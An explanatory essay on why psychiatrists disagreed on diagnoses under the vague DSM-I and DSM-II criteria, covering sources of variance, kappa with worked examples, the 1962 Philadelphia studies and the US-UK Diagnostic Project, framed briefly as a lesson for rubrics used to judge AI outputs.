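# Vague Criteria and Observer Error: Why Psychiatrists Disagreed on Diagnoses, and What It Teaches About Rubrics for Judging AI

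## How two psychiatrists can disagree about one patient

A psychiatrist makes a diagnosis by matching a patient's complaints, behavior and history to a disorder on an official list. Most of these disorders have no laboratory test to settle a doubtful case, so the diagnosis depends on what the clinician hears and sees in an interview and on what the clinician thinks each disorder's name covers. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers began to compare the diagnoses that different psychiatrists gave the same patients, and they found poor agreement. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes one such study, in which ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases and a second opinion had a 57 percent chance of matching the first. Psychiatrists then had to work out whether the disagreement came from the patients, their colleagues or the list.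 People who score AI outputs against written criteria now have a similar problem, because two judges can disagree because of a fault in the criteria or in one of the judges.

### The manuals of 1952 and 1968

The official American list of diagnoses was the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual: Mental Disorders*, published in 1952 and now called DSM-I. It continued a series of manuals that hospitals had used since 1918 to compile statistics on their patients. In *Re-evaluating the DSM-I*, Cooper and Blashfield count 127 entries, a few of which are only record-keeping terms, such as "boarder" and "dead on admission". The *nomenclature* is the list of diagnoses and the descriptions of what each one covers.

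The descriptions were short prose. DSM-I defines the affective, or mood, disorders by "severe mood disturbance, with associated alterations in thought and behavior" that fit the mood. Schizophrenic reactions involve "fundamental disturbances in reality relationships and concept formations", along with disturbances of feeling, behavior and intellect, a tendency to retreat from reality, and delusions and hallucinations. These definitions don't specify how severe a disturbance must be, how many of the listed disturbances a patient must have, how long they must last, or what would rule the diagnosis out. In at least one place the committee left numbers out on purpose. It graded mental deficiency as mild, moderate or severe but set no I.Q. limits for the grades, because "such arbitrary usage of a variable measure is not justifiable in clinical work".

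Psychoanalysis was strong in American psychiatry at the time, but it does not seem to explain why the definitions were loose. Schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness both come from the classification of the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin, and their definitions, quoted above, are loose too. Cooper and Blashfield also dispute some historians' description of DSM-I as heavily Freudian, and their counts are hard to argue with. About 29 percent of the committee were analysts. About 35 percent of the entries have partly psychoanalytic definitions, and 36 percent descend from Kraepelin's classification.

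The second edition, DSM-II, became official on July 1, 1968. *A Guide to the American Psychiatric Association's New Diagnostic Nomenclature* (1968) described it as an advance toward a standard international classification. DSM-II kept the prose style of the first edition. For instance, its description of the "acute schizophrenic episode" says that "in many cases the patient recovers within weeks". Spitzer (1976), in *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis*, quotes this line to show that the manual allowed for recovery. The line is useful to a doctor, but it doesn't help in deciding whether a patient belongs in the category, since a patient who takes four months to recover may be one of the other cases.

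Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, later led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition that replaced such prose with explicit criteria. In 1989, he wrote in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* that DSM-II had contained only "general and often vague descriptions". He was not neutral, since he had led the project that replaced DSM-II, but its entries support his description.

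### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose Ruth, a 34-year-old bookkeeper, comes to an American hospital in 1960. She has felt hopeless and slept badly for a month and has stopped going to work. She hears a voice telling her she is worthless, and she thinks her colleagues talk about her. Two psychiatrists, Adams and Baker, each see her and write down different diagnoses.

Spitzer and his colleagues sorted the possible explanations into five "sources of variance", where variance means disagreement. *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran* lists and briefly explains them.

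*Subject variance* arises when the patient has different conditions at the two examinations. Adams sees Ruth in March and correctly diagnoses a depression, which then lifts. By September she is drinking heavily, and Baker finds her confused and disoriented from alcohol and correctly diagnoses an acute brain syndrome.

In *occasion variance*, the psychiatrists see the same condition in different phases. Suppose Ruth has manic-depressive illness. Adams sees her at her lowest and writes "psychotic depressive reaction". When Baker sees her six weeks later, she has barely slept, talks without a pause and plans to buy the firm she works for, and Baker writes "manic depressive reaction, manic type". Someone who had followed Ruth for a year would see one illness, but it can be hard to tell from the records alone why the diagnosis changed. The Kerman study, which followed patients through repeated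 admissions, points out that a changed diagnosis may reflect the course of the disease, new information or plain unreliability.

*Information variance* arises when the psychiatrists have different information about Ruth, even if they see her on the same afternoon and in the same state. Baker might talk to Ruth's sister, who remembers two earlier episodes of wild spending, while Adams has only Ruth's own account. Or perhaps only Adams asks her whether she hears voices.

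Adams and Baker could also disagree after sitting in on the same interview. Ruth takes a long time to answer and her face hardly moves. Adams takes this for the slowness of depression, Baker takes it for the emotional flatness of schizophrenia, and a third colleague might not notice it at all. When judges notice or interpret the same information differently, the disagreement is called *observation variance*. Some later work splits it in two. *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009) uses "observation" for differences in what raters notice and remember, and "interpretation variance" for differences in the significance they attach to it.

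The last source is *criterion variance*. Adams and Baker agree on every finding: Ruth is depressed, hears a voice, and is suspicious of her colleagues. But they differ over which diagnosis follows. Adams's rule is that a voice calling a hopeless woman worthless is part of her depression. Baker's rule is that lasting voices plus suspicion mean schizophrenia, however sad the patient is. Both can find support in DSM-I. Its affective disorders include altered thinking that is in keeping with the mood, and its schizophrenic reactions include hallucinations with "associated affective" disturbances. Ruth fits both definitions, and neither includes a rule for choosing between them. The manual also lists a "schizo-affective type" as a third option.

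Some clinicians used their own rules, or even their own categories. Cooper and Blashfield describe a committee of the American Psychoanalytic Association that tried, between 1954 and 1958, to collect statistics on treatment using DSM-I diagnoses. The committee sent every participating analyst a free copy of the manual. Over time, fewer analysts returned their forms, and many of those who did left the diagnosis unspecified or gave all their patients the same one. One of the favorite diagnoses was "pseudoneurotic schizophrenia", which is not in DSM-I.

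In 1975 Spitzer, with the psychologist Jean Endicott and the psychiatrist Eli Robins, named differences in the criteria for including and excluding patients as the largest of the five sources of unreliability in psychiatric diagnosis. A 1962 study that asked psychiatrists why they had disagreed had already attributed most of the disagreement to the nomenclature.

### How much of this is error

Two experts can disagree without either making a mistake. A judge makes an *observer error* by misperceiving what is there or misapplying a rule whose meaning is settled. Only part of the list fits that description.

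If Ruth moved from depression to drinking, or from a low phase to a high one, neither psychiatrist erred, and matching diagnoses would have been more worrying. Information variance sometimes reflects poor work and sometimes doesn't. Baker did well to call the sister, but Adams did nothing wrong if the sister couldn't be reached that day. Baker's failure to ask about voices was poor work, though strictly it was a failure of inquiry, since he correctly perceived everything he was shown. Most observer error falls under observation variance, for example if Ruth wept through the interview but Baker's notes describe her as calm.

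Criterion variance is observer error only when a settled rule exists and someone breaks it. If DSM-I had assigned voices of this kind to the affective disorders, Baker would have been mistaken, but it had no such rule for him to misapply.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The Kerman study recommends training clinicians in interviewing and related techniques to reduce information and observation variance. Training may also reduce criterion variance if a teacher teaches every student the same unwritten rule, but the agreement is then limited to that teacher's students. More careful observation would not resolve Adams and Baker's disagreement, because they already agree on what they saw.

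### Reliability, validity and kappa

*Reliability* is the degree to which independent judges of the same case reach the same result. If Adams and Baker separately diagnose the same patients and agree on most of them, their diagnoses are reliable, even if they are wrong.

*Validity* is the degree to which a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure. Aboraya and colleagues give the example of a scale that is always ten pounds off, so repeated weighings agree with each other but are all wrong.

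The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of patients on whom two judges agree, but it can mislead badly. Suppose Adams and Baker each diagnose an uncommon disorder in five out of 100 patients, and never in the same patient. They disagree about every patient either of them diagnosed with it, yet their agreement rate is 90 percent because neither diagnosed it in the other 90 patients.

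*Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_c$ is the share expected if each judge assigned the diagnosis at random, at his actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the pair who never pick the same patient, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 on "yes" plus 0.95 × 0.95 on "no", or 0.905. Their 90 percent agreement is slightly worse than chance, so kappa is −0.05.

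Two less extreme cases, each with 100 patients, show how kappa behaves:

| | Commoner diagnosis | Rarer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both psychiatrists diagnose it | 20 | 5 |
| Only Adams does | 10 | 5 |
| Only Baker does | 10 | 5 |
| Neither does | 60 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.44 |

In the first column, each psychiatrist makes the diagnosis in 30 patients. By chance, they would agree on "yes" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and on "no" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a total of 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52. In the second column, each makes the diagnosis in 10 patients. Raw agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement rises to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

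Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to chance disagreements. For the more common diagnosis, the psychiatrists had 20 disagreements, and chance would produce 42. For the rarer one, they had 10, and chance would produce only 18, because two people who nearly always answer "no" rarely disagree. Kappa is lower for the rarer diagnosis because 10 out of 18 is a larger proportion than 20 out of 42.

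Part of that drop is real, since Baker confirmed 20 of Adams's 30 more common diagnoses but only 5 of his 10 rarer ones. But rarity can lower kappa even when the psychiatrists' skill stays the same. If each correctly identifies 90 percent of the patients who have a disorder (their *sensitivity*) and 90 percent of those who do not (their *specificity*), and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of patients however common the disorder is. Kappa, however, will be 0.64 if half the patients have the disorder, 0.39 if a tenth do, and 0.25 if one in twenty does. Statisticians call the share of patients who have a disorder its *base rate*, and because of this effect some have advised against using kappa when the base rate is 5 percent or lower.

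In real clinics, however, diagnostic accuracy may change with the base rate. *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) compared DSM-III and DSM-IV diagnoses of drug dependence in 370 substance users from eight clinical sites. The comparison covered everyone, then only regular users, then only people with at least one sign of dependence. Each step raised the base rate, which by the standard argument should have raised kappa at first, at least for the drugs that few people depended on. Instead, kappa fell at every step. For opiates it went from 0.90 to 0.84 to 0.73. The full sample contained many people who had hardly used the drug in question and were easy to rule out, so specificity was highest where the disorder was rarest. The study applied two sets of rules to the same interview data, so it is not direct evidence about two clinicians, but it shows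 that rarity can raise or lower kappa, depending on how clear-cut the negative cases are.

Spitzer pointed out in 1976 that a classification procedure is reliable or unreliable only as applied to a specific population. Cooper and Blashfield cite American figures from 1955 that suggest how much populations could differ. Schizophrenic reactions made up 51 percent of diagnoses among psychiatric inpatients, while all the psychotic disorders together made up 20 percent of adult diagnoses in outpatient clinics. The same two psychiatrists, with the same manual and habits, could well have had a different kappa for schizophrenia on the ward than at the clinic.

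### One interview or two

A kappa also depends on how the researchers arranged for two judges to see one patient. There are two main ways of doing it.

In a *joint-rating design*, the judges score the same interview, either live or from a recording. Ruth cannot change between the first judge and the second, and both hear the same answers, so the design removes subject, occasion and information variance. Observation and criterion variance remain. *Assessment of reliability in multicenter collaborative research with a videotape approach* describes an example from a large American study of depression. Raters of quite different backgrounds scored videotaped interviews and reached high reliability, with the help of explicit criteria, structured interviews and careful training. Agreement is probably slightly higher still in a live joint rating, because the silent judge can hear which answers the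 interviewer thought worth pursuing and may guess the diagnosis from that.

Written case descriptions work in the same way, since every judge reads the same words, but agreement can still be low. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, a recent survey of clinicians on several continents, found that two clinicians reading the same case agreed on the diagnosis only about half the time. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa. None of the clinicians interviewed the patient, so differences in their questions or in the patient's condition that day could not explain the disagreement. It had to come from how they read the case and what rules they applied to it. Colleagues who trained in the same hospital might agree more often.

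In a *test-retest design*, each judge interviews the person separately, so all five sources of variance can contribute to disagreement. The sociologist Lee Robins used this design to check a new interview schedule, with psychiatrists and lay interviewers independently questioning the same 216 people. It is the harder test and is closer to ordinary practice, where a second opinion normally involves a second interview. Researchers can limit subject and occasion variance by keeping the gap between interviews short. One early study that Aboraya and colleagues review left about three days between interviews and found 63 percent agreement on 90 outpatients. A short gap reduces information variance much less, because people describe themselves differently from one interview to the next.

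In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, participants went through a diagnostic interview twice. Changes in what the women reported accounted for 73 percent of the mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American manual, and 92 percent under ICD-11, the current international classification. The study classifies all of these changes as information variance, but some look more like occasion variance, since it partly attributes them to symptoms varying with stress and circumstance.

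For these reasons, a joint-rating kappa is usually higher than a test-retest kappa for the same diagnosis, and a gap between the two is not evidence that one group of psychiatrists was better than the other. Researchers who want to know why raters disagreed can combine the designs. The 2009 study of depression ratings did this by videotaping and transcribing 30 pairs of interviews. When two scores differed, the researchers could check whether the raters had asked different questions or had scored the same answer differently.

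## The 1962 study that asked psychiatrists why they disagreed

Several researchers had studied disagreement among psychiatrists before 1962, but their designs made it hard to find the cause. In 1949 Ash had three psychiatrists assess the same patients. All three agreed on the major category, the broadest level of the classification, for only 45 percent of the patients, according to *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology*, a 1962 review. In 1952 Mehlman divided 597 mental hospital patients among nine psychiatrists and another 1,358 among sixteen. Only one psychiatrist diagnosed each patient, so Mehlman compared the psychiatrists' diagnostic tendencies, which differed far more than chance could explain. If nobody steered particular kinds of patients to particular doctors, the differences came from the doctors' habits. But a habit of diagnosing schizophrenia could come from the doctor's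 own definition of schizophrenia, an interviewing style that brings out odd ideas, or a readiness to see flat emotion in anyone who is tired.

In 1956, Schmidt and Fonda compared the diagnoses that psychiatrists and residents (doctors still in training) gave to 426 state hospital patients. Fichman and Edwards, in *A Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis*, report a correlation of 0.90 for broad classes such as organic disorders, which have a physical cause in the brain. The doctors agreed on the specific subtype in only half the cases, and they hardly agreed at all within the neuroses and the character disorders. Fichman and Edwards point out that the raters differed in experience, so some of the disagreement may have come from beginners' mistakes rather than from badly defined categories in the manual.

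In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Aaron Beck, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania who later became known for cognitive therapy, reviewed the systematic studies and judged their findings inconclusive because of similar problems with their methods. He proposed varying the important conditions to see how each affected agreement. These were the psychiatrists' experience, the time between interviews, the use of information from outside the interview, and the fineness of the diagnostic categories, which is the only one of the four that depends on the manual.

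### Two psychiatrists for each of 153 patients

Beck then ran a study with four colleagues at the university and at Philadelphia General Hospital. *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), the second paper with that title, describes a design meant to remove anything that would artificially lower or raise agreement. Two psychiatrists independently examined each of 153 patients, and each chose a diagnosis from the standard nomenclature without knowing the other's choice. This is a test-retest design, as defined earlier.

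The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54 percent of the patients. Beck and colleagues note that this was significantly better than chance and better than in comparable studies. But we would expect two psychiatrists to beat chance, and how far these pairs beat it depends on how often they used each diagnosis. If they had spread the patients evenly over ten diagnoses, chance agreement would be 10 percent and kappa would be (0.54 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.49. If they had put most patients in a few common diagnoses, raising chance agreement to 25 percent, kappa would be 0.39.

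The psychiatrists also recorded how sure they were. When both were certain, they agreed 81 percent of the time, significantly more than in the remaining cases. Overall agreement was 54 percent, so if both were certain about a third of the patients, they agreed on about 40 percent of the others. If both were certain about half, they agreed on only 27 percent of the others. So the psychiatrists had a fair idea of which patients were hard to classify. Both vague definitions and poor interviews would produce this pattern. A loose description of schizophrenia works well enough for a patient who resembles the textbook case but fails for someone like Ruth, the depressed bookkeeper with the accusing voice. A doctor who has heard a muddled history is also less certain, and less likely to match a colleague, however good the manual is.

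In the other 19 percent of the "certain" cases, two psychiatrists examined the same patient, and both felt sure, but they recorded different diagnoses. Uncertainty about borderline cases can't explain these disagreements. Either the two had learned different things from the patient, or they held different rules and had never had reason to doubt them.

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreements were narrower than they looked. Where both gave an alternative diagnosis as well as a preferred one, Beck and colleagues counted a match if the two psychiatrists had at least one diagnosis in common. By this standard, they agreed 82 percent of the time. If that rate held for all the patients, 28 of every 46 pairs who disagreed on the preferred diagnosis still shared a diagnosis. Adams and Baker, the two psychiatrists who saw Ruth, could easily be such a pair. Adams prefers psychotic depression and puts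 schizophrenia second, and Baker has them the other way round.

However, part of the rise to 82 percent comes from counting more diagnoses, because when each psychiatrist gives two, there are four possible matches instead of one. If two people each pick one of ten diagnoses at random, they will match 10 percent of the time, but if each picks two, they will share at least one 38 percent of the time. Beck and colleagues concluded only that the psychiatrists "may have been closer" than the preferred diagnoses indicated.

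Finally, the psychiatrists rated how depressed each patient was on a four-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other for 99 percent of the patients. This number is easy to overread, because two people can often come this close by chance. If they choose at random and use every point equally often, they will land within one point of each other 62.5 percent of the time. If they use the two middle points 80 percent of the time, that rises to 82 percent. "Within one point" is also a much more forgiving standard than "the same diagnosis". Still, 99 percent is well above either figure. The psychiatrists very rarely differed greatly over how depressed a patient was, so such differences can't explain many of their failures to agree on a diagnosis. For example, Adams and Baker might both rate Ruth a 3 and still disagree about her diagnosis.

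### Forty disagreements and their reasons

To find out why psychiatrists disagreed, Ward, Beck, Mendelson and colleagues asked them, and reported the results in *The Psychiatric Nomenclature*, also published in 1962. According to Aboraya and colleagues, an experienced psychiatrist interviewed the patient, and after the patient had rested for a few minutes, a second psychiatrist did the same. The two psychiatrists then met to compare diagnoses and, if these differed, agreed on the reason.

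They attributed 5 percent of the disagreements to inconstancy of the patient, 32.5 percent to inconstancy of the clinician and 62.5 percent to inadequacy of the nomenclature.

These percentages probably describe 40 disagreements. If they are exact, they give whole numbers of cases only when the total is a multiple of 40. Out of 40 disagreements, 5 percent is 2, 32.5 percent is 13 and 62.5 percent is 25. The two Philadelphia papers share authors and a method, so the disagreements most likely came from the 153 patients. The pairs agreed on 54 percent of those patients, which leaves about 70 disagreements, too few for the next multiple, 80.

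If that is right, the pairs coded 40 of about 70 disagreements, and roughly 30 have no recorded reason. The manual's share of all the disagreements could then range from 36 percent (25 out of 70), if it caused none of those 30, to 79 percent, if it caused all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the 62.5 percent figure describes the whole series only if the 40 coded disagreements were typical of it.

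### What clearer wording could have fixed

The category "inadequacy of the nomenclature" seems to have covered three complaints: unclear criteria, impractically fine distinctions, and the requirement to choose one main diagnosis for a patient who fitted several. Because later psychiatrists responded to the problem by writing explicit criteria, the phrase is easily misread as meaning only "vague definitions".

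Clearer wording fixes unclear criteria. If DSM-I had assigned voices like Ruth's to one disorder or the other, Adams and Baker would have stopped disagreeing, or it would at least have been clear which of them was wrong.

More precise criteria help much less when a distinction is too fine. Suppose Adams and Baker settle on depression. DSM-I still asks them to choose between "psychotic depressive reaction" and "manic depressive reaction, depressed type", and the choice depends partly on whether Ruth has had earlier episodes. Even if the committee had stated that test precisely, the psychiatrists would still be guessing if Ruth were vague about a bad winter eight years ago and nobody else remembered it. The practical remedy is to merge the two categories or find better information about the past. Schmidt and Fonda found good agreement on broad classes and poor agreement on subtypes, which is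 what one would expect if many of the manual's distinctions were too fine in this way, though the residents' inexperience makes that evidence harder to interpret.

Clearer definitions may not help when psychiatrists have to choose one main diagnosis. A man might have drunk heavily for years and had crippling anxiety since before he started drinking. Two psychiatrists could agree on every detail of both problems, yet one might record the drinking as the main diagnosis and the other the anxiety. Sharpening the definition of either disorder wouldn't resolve this, because the man meets both. The psychiatrists would need either permission to record two diagnoses of equal rank or a rule for which one comes first. A rewritten manual could supply such a rule, but it would be a rule about the whole list of disorders and would have to be somewhat arbitrary. Aboraya and colleagues similarly argue that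 most patients don't resemble the classic descriptions, so choosing a category for them requires an arbitrary decision, which may itself make diagnoses unreliable.

The 82 percent figure suggests that forced choice was common. A psychiatrist who writes down a preferred diagnosis and an alternative is often, though not always, someone who wanted to write down both. (The alternative may also be a real second guess, in which case the psychiatrist thinks the patient has one disorder and isn't sure which.)

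So, as the psychiatrists sorted the 40 cases, clearer definitions could have fixed at most the 25 attributed to the nomenclature. If unclear criteria accounted for half of those 25, clearer definitions would have addressed about 31 percent of the coded disagreements, roughly the share attributed to the clinicians themselves. Aboraya and colleagues cite the study when they write that psychiatrists have known for decades that the absence of clear criteria is an important source of unreliability. That is a fair use of the study, but it would be a mistake to treat 62.5 percent of the cases as the size of that source.

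### Where the three groups overlap

The Philadelphia categories came before the five sources of variance that Spitzer and his colleagues set out, and they divide the reasons for disagreement differently. The table shows the closest matches between the two lists.

| What the psychiatrists blamed | Share | Cases, if 40 | Closest sources of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 5% | 2 | Subject and occasion variance, but also information variance |
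| The clinician | 32.5% | 13 | Information and observation variance, and some criterion variance |
| The nomenclature | 62.5% | 25 | Mostly criterion variance |

The disagreements counted in the patient's row may not reflect a change in the patient's condition. A depression does not lift in the few minutes between two interviews, and a manic phase rarely begins in that time, but what the patient says can change. Ruth might tell Adams about the voice, see him write it down, and decide not to mention it to Baker. She might also be tired by then, or have remembered something. If the two "inconstant" patients were like this, the psychiatrists had different information about an unchanged condition, and subject and occasion variance may have contributed nothing.

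The border between the clinician and the nomenclature is more important, because the conclusion depends on it. The cases attributed to the clinician included some in which the two psychiatrists weighed the same symptoms differently. Adams, for example, thinks Ruth's despair matters more than her suspicions, while Baker thinks the opposite. Weighing symptoms is part of getting from findings to a diagnosis, and DSM-I didn't say how to do it, so neither man could have looked up the correct answer and neither broke a rule. Under the definitions used here, their disagreement is criterion variance and belongs with the cases attributed to the nomenclature.

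Aboraya and colleagues give an example that is harder to classify. A clinician trained to think about development may explain a patient's hallucinations as the result of past abuse, while a biologically minded colleague takes them as a sign of schizophrenia. The two may differ in how they interpret the symptom, which would be observation variance, or in the rule they use to get from the symptom to a diagnosis. It depends on whether they would describe the hallucinations in the same way before naming a disorder, and two psychiatrists talking after the interview might never find that out. The article's summary lists nomenclature as a separate cause of unreliability, but the article then discusses it under clinician factors, which suggests that the two are hard to separate.

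Psychiatrists could also mistakenly blame the criteria for a disagreement caused by observer error. Two psychiatrists who differ over whether a patient's emotions are "flat" may complain that the manual doesn't define flatness. Perhaps it should, but they may have disagreed because one of them was looking at his notes when the patient's eyes filled with tears.

With only 40 cases, reclassifying a few would change the result substantially. If all 13 cases attributed to the clinicians were really differences in weighing, the manual would account for 38 of the 40. If six of the 25 attributed to the manual were really differences in what the psychiatrists noticed or asked, the two causes would tie at 19 each.

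### How far to trust the 62.5 percent

Suppose the psychiatrists sorted every case correctly, and that the 40 were a random sample of disagreements like these. The 95 percent confidence interval for the nomenclature's share runs from about 47 to 76 percent, so the data don't quite establish that the manual caused most of the disagreement. The evidence that it caused more than the clinicians did is a little stronger. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 13, in either direction, would occur about 7 percent of the time. That is decent evidence, though weaker than a figure given to one decimal place suggests.

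The sorting is the larger worry because the psychiatrists who did it were the ones who had disagreed. Adams and Baker work in the same city, quite possibly in the same department, and would find it much more pleasant to agree that the manual is hopeless than to say that one of them missed something about Ruth. Politeness can't be the whole explanation, since the psychiatrists blamed themselves or each other for nearly a third of the cases. But if it led them to blame the manual instead of themselves or each other in just six cases, that would be enough to produce the manual's lead.

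A joint meeting also provides no check on the reasons themselves, because two people who talk until they agree will reach agreement whether or not their reasons are sound. *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology* describes a study of British Army officer candidates in which physicians who met to make or reconcile their ratings reached high agreement, although the agreement between individuals "was not high". The individual reliability coefficient was 0.65 for a candidate's general suitability, and the median across all the traits was 0.47. If Ward and colleagues had asked each psychiatrist to write down a reason before the meeting, they could have measured how reliable the reasons were. An outsider with recordings of both interviews could have checked the reasons even better, because each psychiatrist knew the other's interview only from the other's account.

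The coding scheme also seems to have allowed only one reason per case, since the shares add up to exactly 100 percent. But disagreements often have two. Suppose Baker asked Ruth about voices and Adams didn't, and they would also have disagreed about what hearing voices implies. Fixing either problem alone would leave them with different diagnoses. The case would still have to go under one heading, and the psychiatrists would probably choose whichever problem came up first in their conversation.

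Because the shares have to add up to 100 percent, they also depend on which causes the design let in. The interviews were only a few minutes apart, which left patients almost no time to change, and excluding one cause of disagreement raises the shares of the others. If a gap of several weeks had added ten disagreements due to real change, the manual's share would have dropped from 62.5 to 50 percent with the same manual. Over longer periods the effect could be large. In a 1938 study that Aboraya and colleagues review, Masserman and Carmichael followed 100 patients after discharge from a mental hospital and found that 40 of the diagnoses needed "major revision" a year later. Some of those first diagnoses must have been wrong from the start, but a year is also long enough for an illness to produce different symptoms. Ward and colleagues were right to keep the gap short, since they wanted to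 know about the psychiatrists and the manual, but their 5 percent shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much patients contribute to disagreement in ordinary practice.

The pairs discussed only the cases on which they differed, so the study missed any mistake that led both psychiatrists to the same diagnosis. If neither Adams nor Baker asks Ruth how much she drinks, they may both call her depressed. Two psychiatrists from one hospital may also fill a gap in the manual with the same local custom, and so agree on cases where the manual gave them no help. The study therefore understates both the clinicians' mistakes and the manual's vagueness, and we can't tell from 40 disagreements which it understates more. Local customs may well have mattered, though, since Beck and his co-authors all belonged to the same two Philadelphia departments. Psychiatrists drawn from several cities might have had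 more reason to blame the manual.

Together, these objections weaken the number more than the general conclusion. The manual could have been a minor cause only if the psychiatrists had wrongly blamed it for a great many disagreements. They seem to have made some errors in the other direction too, since some of the disagreements they blamed on themselves look like criterion variance. Beck's own figures also support the general conclusion, and they don't depend on anyone's explanations. Pairs who rated depression so similarly, and who so often had a diagnosis in common, were probably seeing much the same things in the patient but had trouble choosing a category for her. The study supports the view that the nomenclature was a major cause of disagreement, and probably the largest, but its results don't establish whether the manual's share was closer to half or three quarters.

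In 2007, Aboraya asked a small group of clinicians much the same question and got a different answer. Psychiatric Times reports that they blamed poor diagnostic agreement more on clinicians than on the classification. By then American psychiatrists had had explicit criteria for 27 years, so both groups may have been right about the manuals they knew.

### What the researchers recommended

Beck and colleagues suggest that psychiatry could improve diagnosis through better training in diagnostic skills, finding the defects in current interviewing techniques, and more uniform clinical procedures. The first two are remedies for clinicians. The third might include shared definitions, but the paper doesn't mention them. Nor does it call for a new manual, although its results would lead one to expect that.

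This seems to conflict with a companion paper from the same year, with several of the same authors, which attributed nearly two thirds of the disagreements to the nomenclature. But training can reduce criterion variance too, at least within one department, and a department can start training its staff immediately, whereas only the American Psychiatric Association could rewrite its manual. The researchers also may not have considered the 62.5 percent decisive. Either way, they did not treat a better manual as the only remedy, and by their own count it would not have prevented 15 of the 40 disagreements, 13 attributed to the clinician and 2 to the patient.

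A British group asked the same question a year earlier. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Assessment* (Kreitman, Sainsbury and colleagues, 1961) reports a study at Graylingwell Hospital in Chichester, where Sainsbury was comparing community and hospital care for the mentally ill. That comparison would mean little if the psychiatrists assessing the patients couldn't agree, so the group studied in detail how reliable their assessments were, and particularly why they sometimes disagreed. Chichester had an advantage over a university department because its service met all the psychiatric needs of the district, so its doctors saw a wide range of patients in varied settings under ordinary National Health Service conditions.

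The British study found 63 percent agreement on 90 outpatients, with about three days between interviews, while the Philadelphia study found 54 percent on 153 patients, with a few minutes between interviews. If change in the patient were an important cause of disagreement over such short periods, the British figure should have been lower, because those patients had more time to change. With samples of this size the difference could easily be chance, and one group may have used finer diagnostic categories than the other, which would shift the percentages by itself. But the comparison gives no sign that a few days' delay reduced agreement much, which fits the small share of disagreements that the Philadelphia psychiatrists attributed to their patients.

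## Comparing American and British psychiatrists on the same patients

The Philadelphia study relied on psychiatrists' own explanations of why they had disagreed. Researchers can avoid relying on such explanations by using a joint-rating design, in which every judge rates the same material, such as a film. This removes subject, occasion and information variance.

This method is more informative when the judges come from two groups with different training. Careless observation would scatter both groups' diagnoses in roughly the same way, so if one group leans toward schizophrenia and the other toward depression, the cause is probably something the members of each group share. In the 1960s, American and British psychiatrists were an obvious pair to compare because their hospitals' statistics differed so much.

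### One research team in two countries

American public mental hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia in a much larger share of their new patients than British ones did, and manic-depressive illness in a much smaller share. In the figures usually quoted, hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia in about six in ten New York patients and about a third of London patients. The gap could have arisen because New Yorkers had more schizophrenia, because Londoners with schizophrenia stayed out of hospital more often, or because doctors in the two cities gave the same kind of patient different diagnoses.

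The US-UK Diagnostic Project, whose researchers included the psychiatrists John Cooper and Robert Kendell, tried to find out which it was. Its staff examined hospital patients aged 20 to 59 in both countries, using a semi-structured interview, which sets the topics but leaves the interviewer some freedom to follow up. They also reviewed case records systematically and showed videotaped interviews to samples of psychiatrists. Zubin (1969) described the project's instruments as an objective basis for making reliable diagnoses.

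Each patient in the interview study had two diagnoses, one from the hospital's own doctors and one from the project. If schizophrenia was really more common among the American patients, the project's diagnoses should show the same gap as the hospitals'. If doctors in the two countries were using the word "schizophrenia" differently, the gap should be smaller in the project's diagnoses.

Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English area mental hospital. The difference between the two series was smaller in the project's diagnoses than in the hospitals' own. Some difference remained, and the researchers concluded that the patients themselves also differed clinically. The project drew a stronger overall conclusion about the national statistics, attributing the reported difference between the countries to the different criteria behind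 their hospitals' routine diagnoses.

These conclusions are compatible if the patients did differ, but too little or in the wrong ways to produce the national gap. For example, a hospital can admit more heavy drinkers without admitting more people with schizophrenia. If the New York and London figures are accurate and the patients were otherwise alike, about 27 of every 100 New York patients were diagnosed with schizophrenia but would not have received that diagnosis in London.

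According to *The psychiatric interview* (Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas, 2012), the project demonstrated that a standardized interview and shared diagnostic criteria could minimize the differences. The comparison is good evidence that much of the gap came from the hospitals' doctors, but it can't separate their definitions from their interviewing habits, because the project's staff changed both at once. If a New York doctor always asked about voices and rarely asked about guilt or sleep, he would find more schizophrenia than a London colleague who used the same definition.

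### Eight videotapes

The videotapes avoided this problem because the psychiatrists watching them couldn't question the patients. The project showed interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large groups of psychiatrists from the eastern United States and around the British Isles. Including patients from both countries was a sensible precaution. If all the patients had been English, the American psychiatrists might have misread an unfamiliar accent or a reserved manner.

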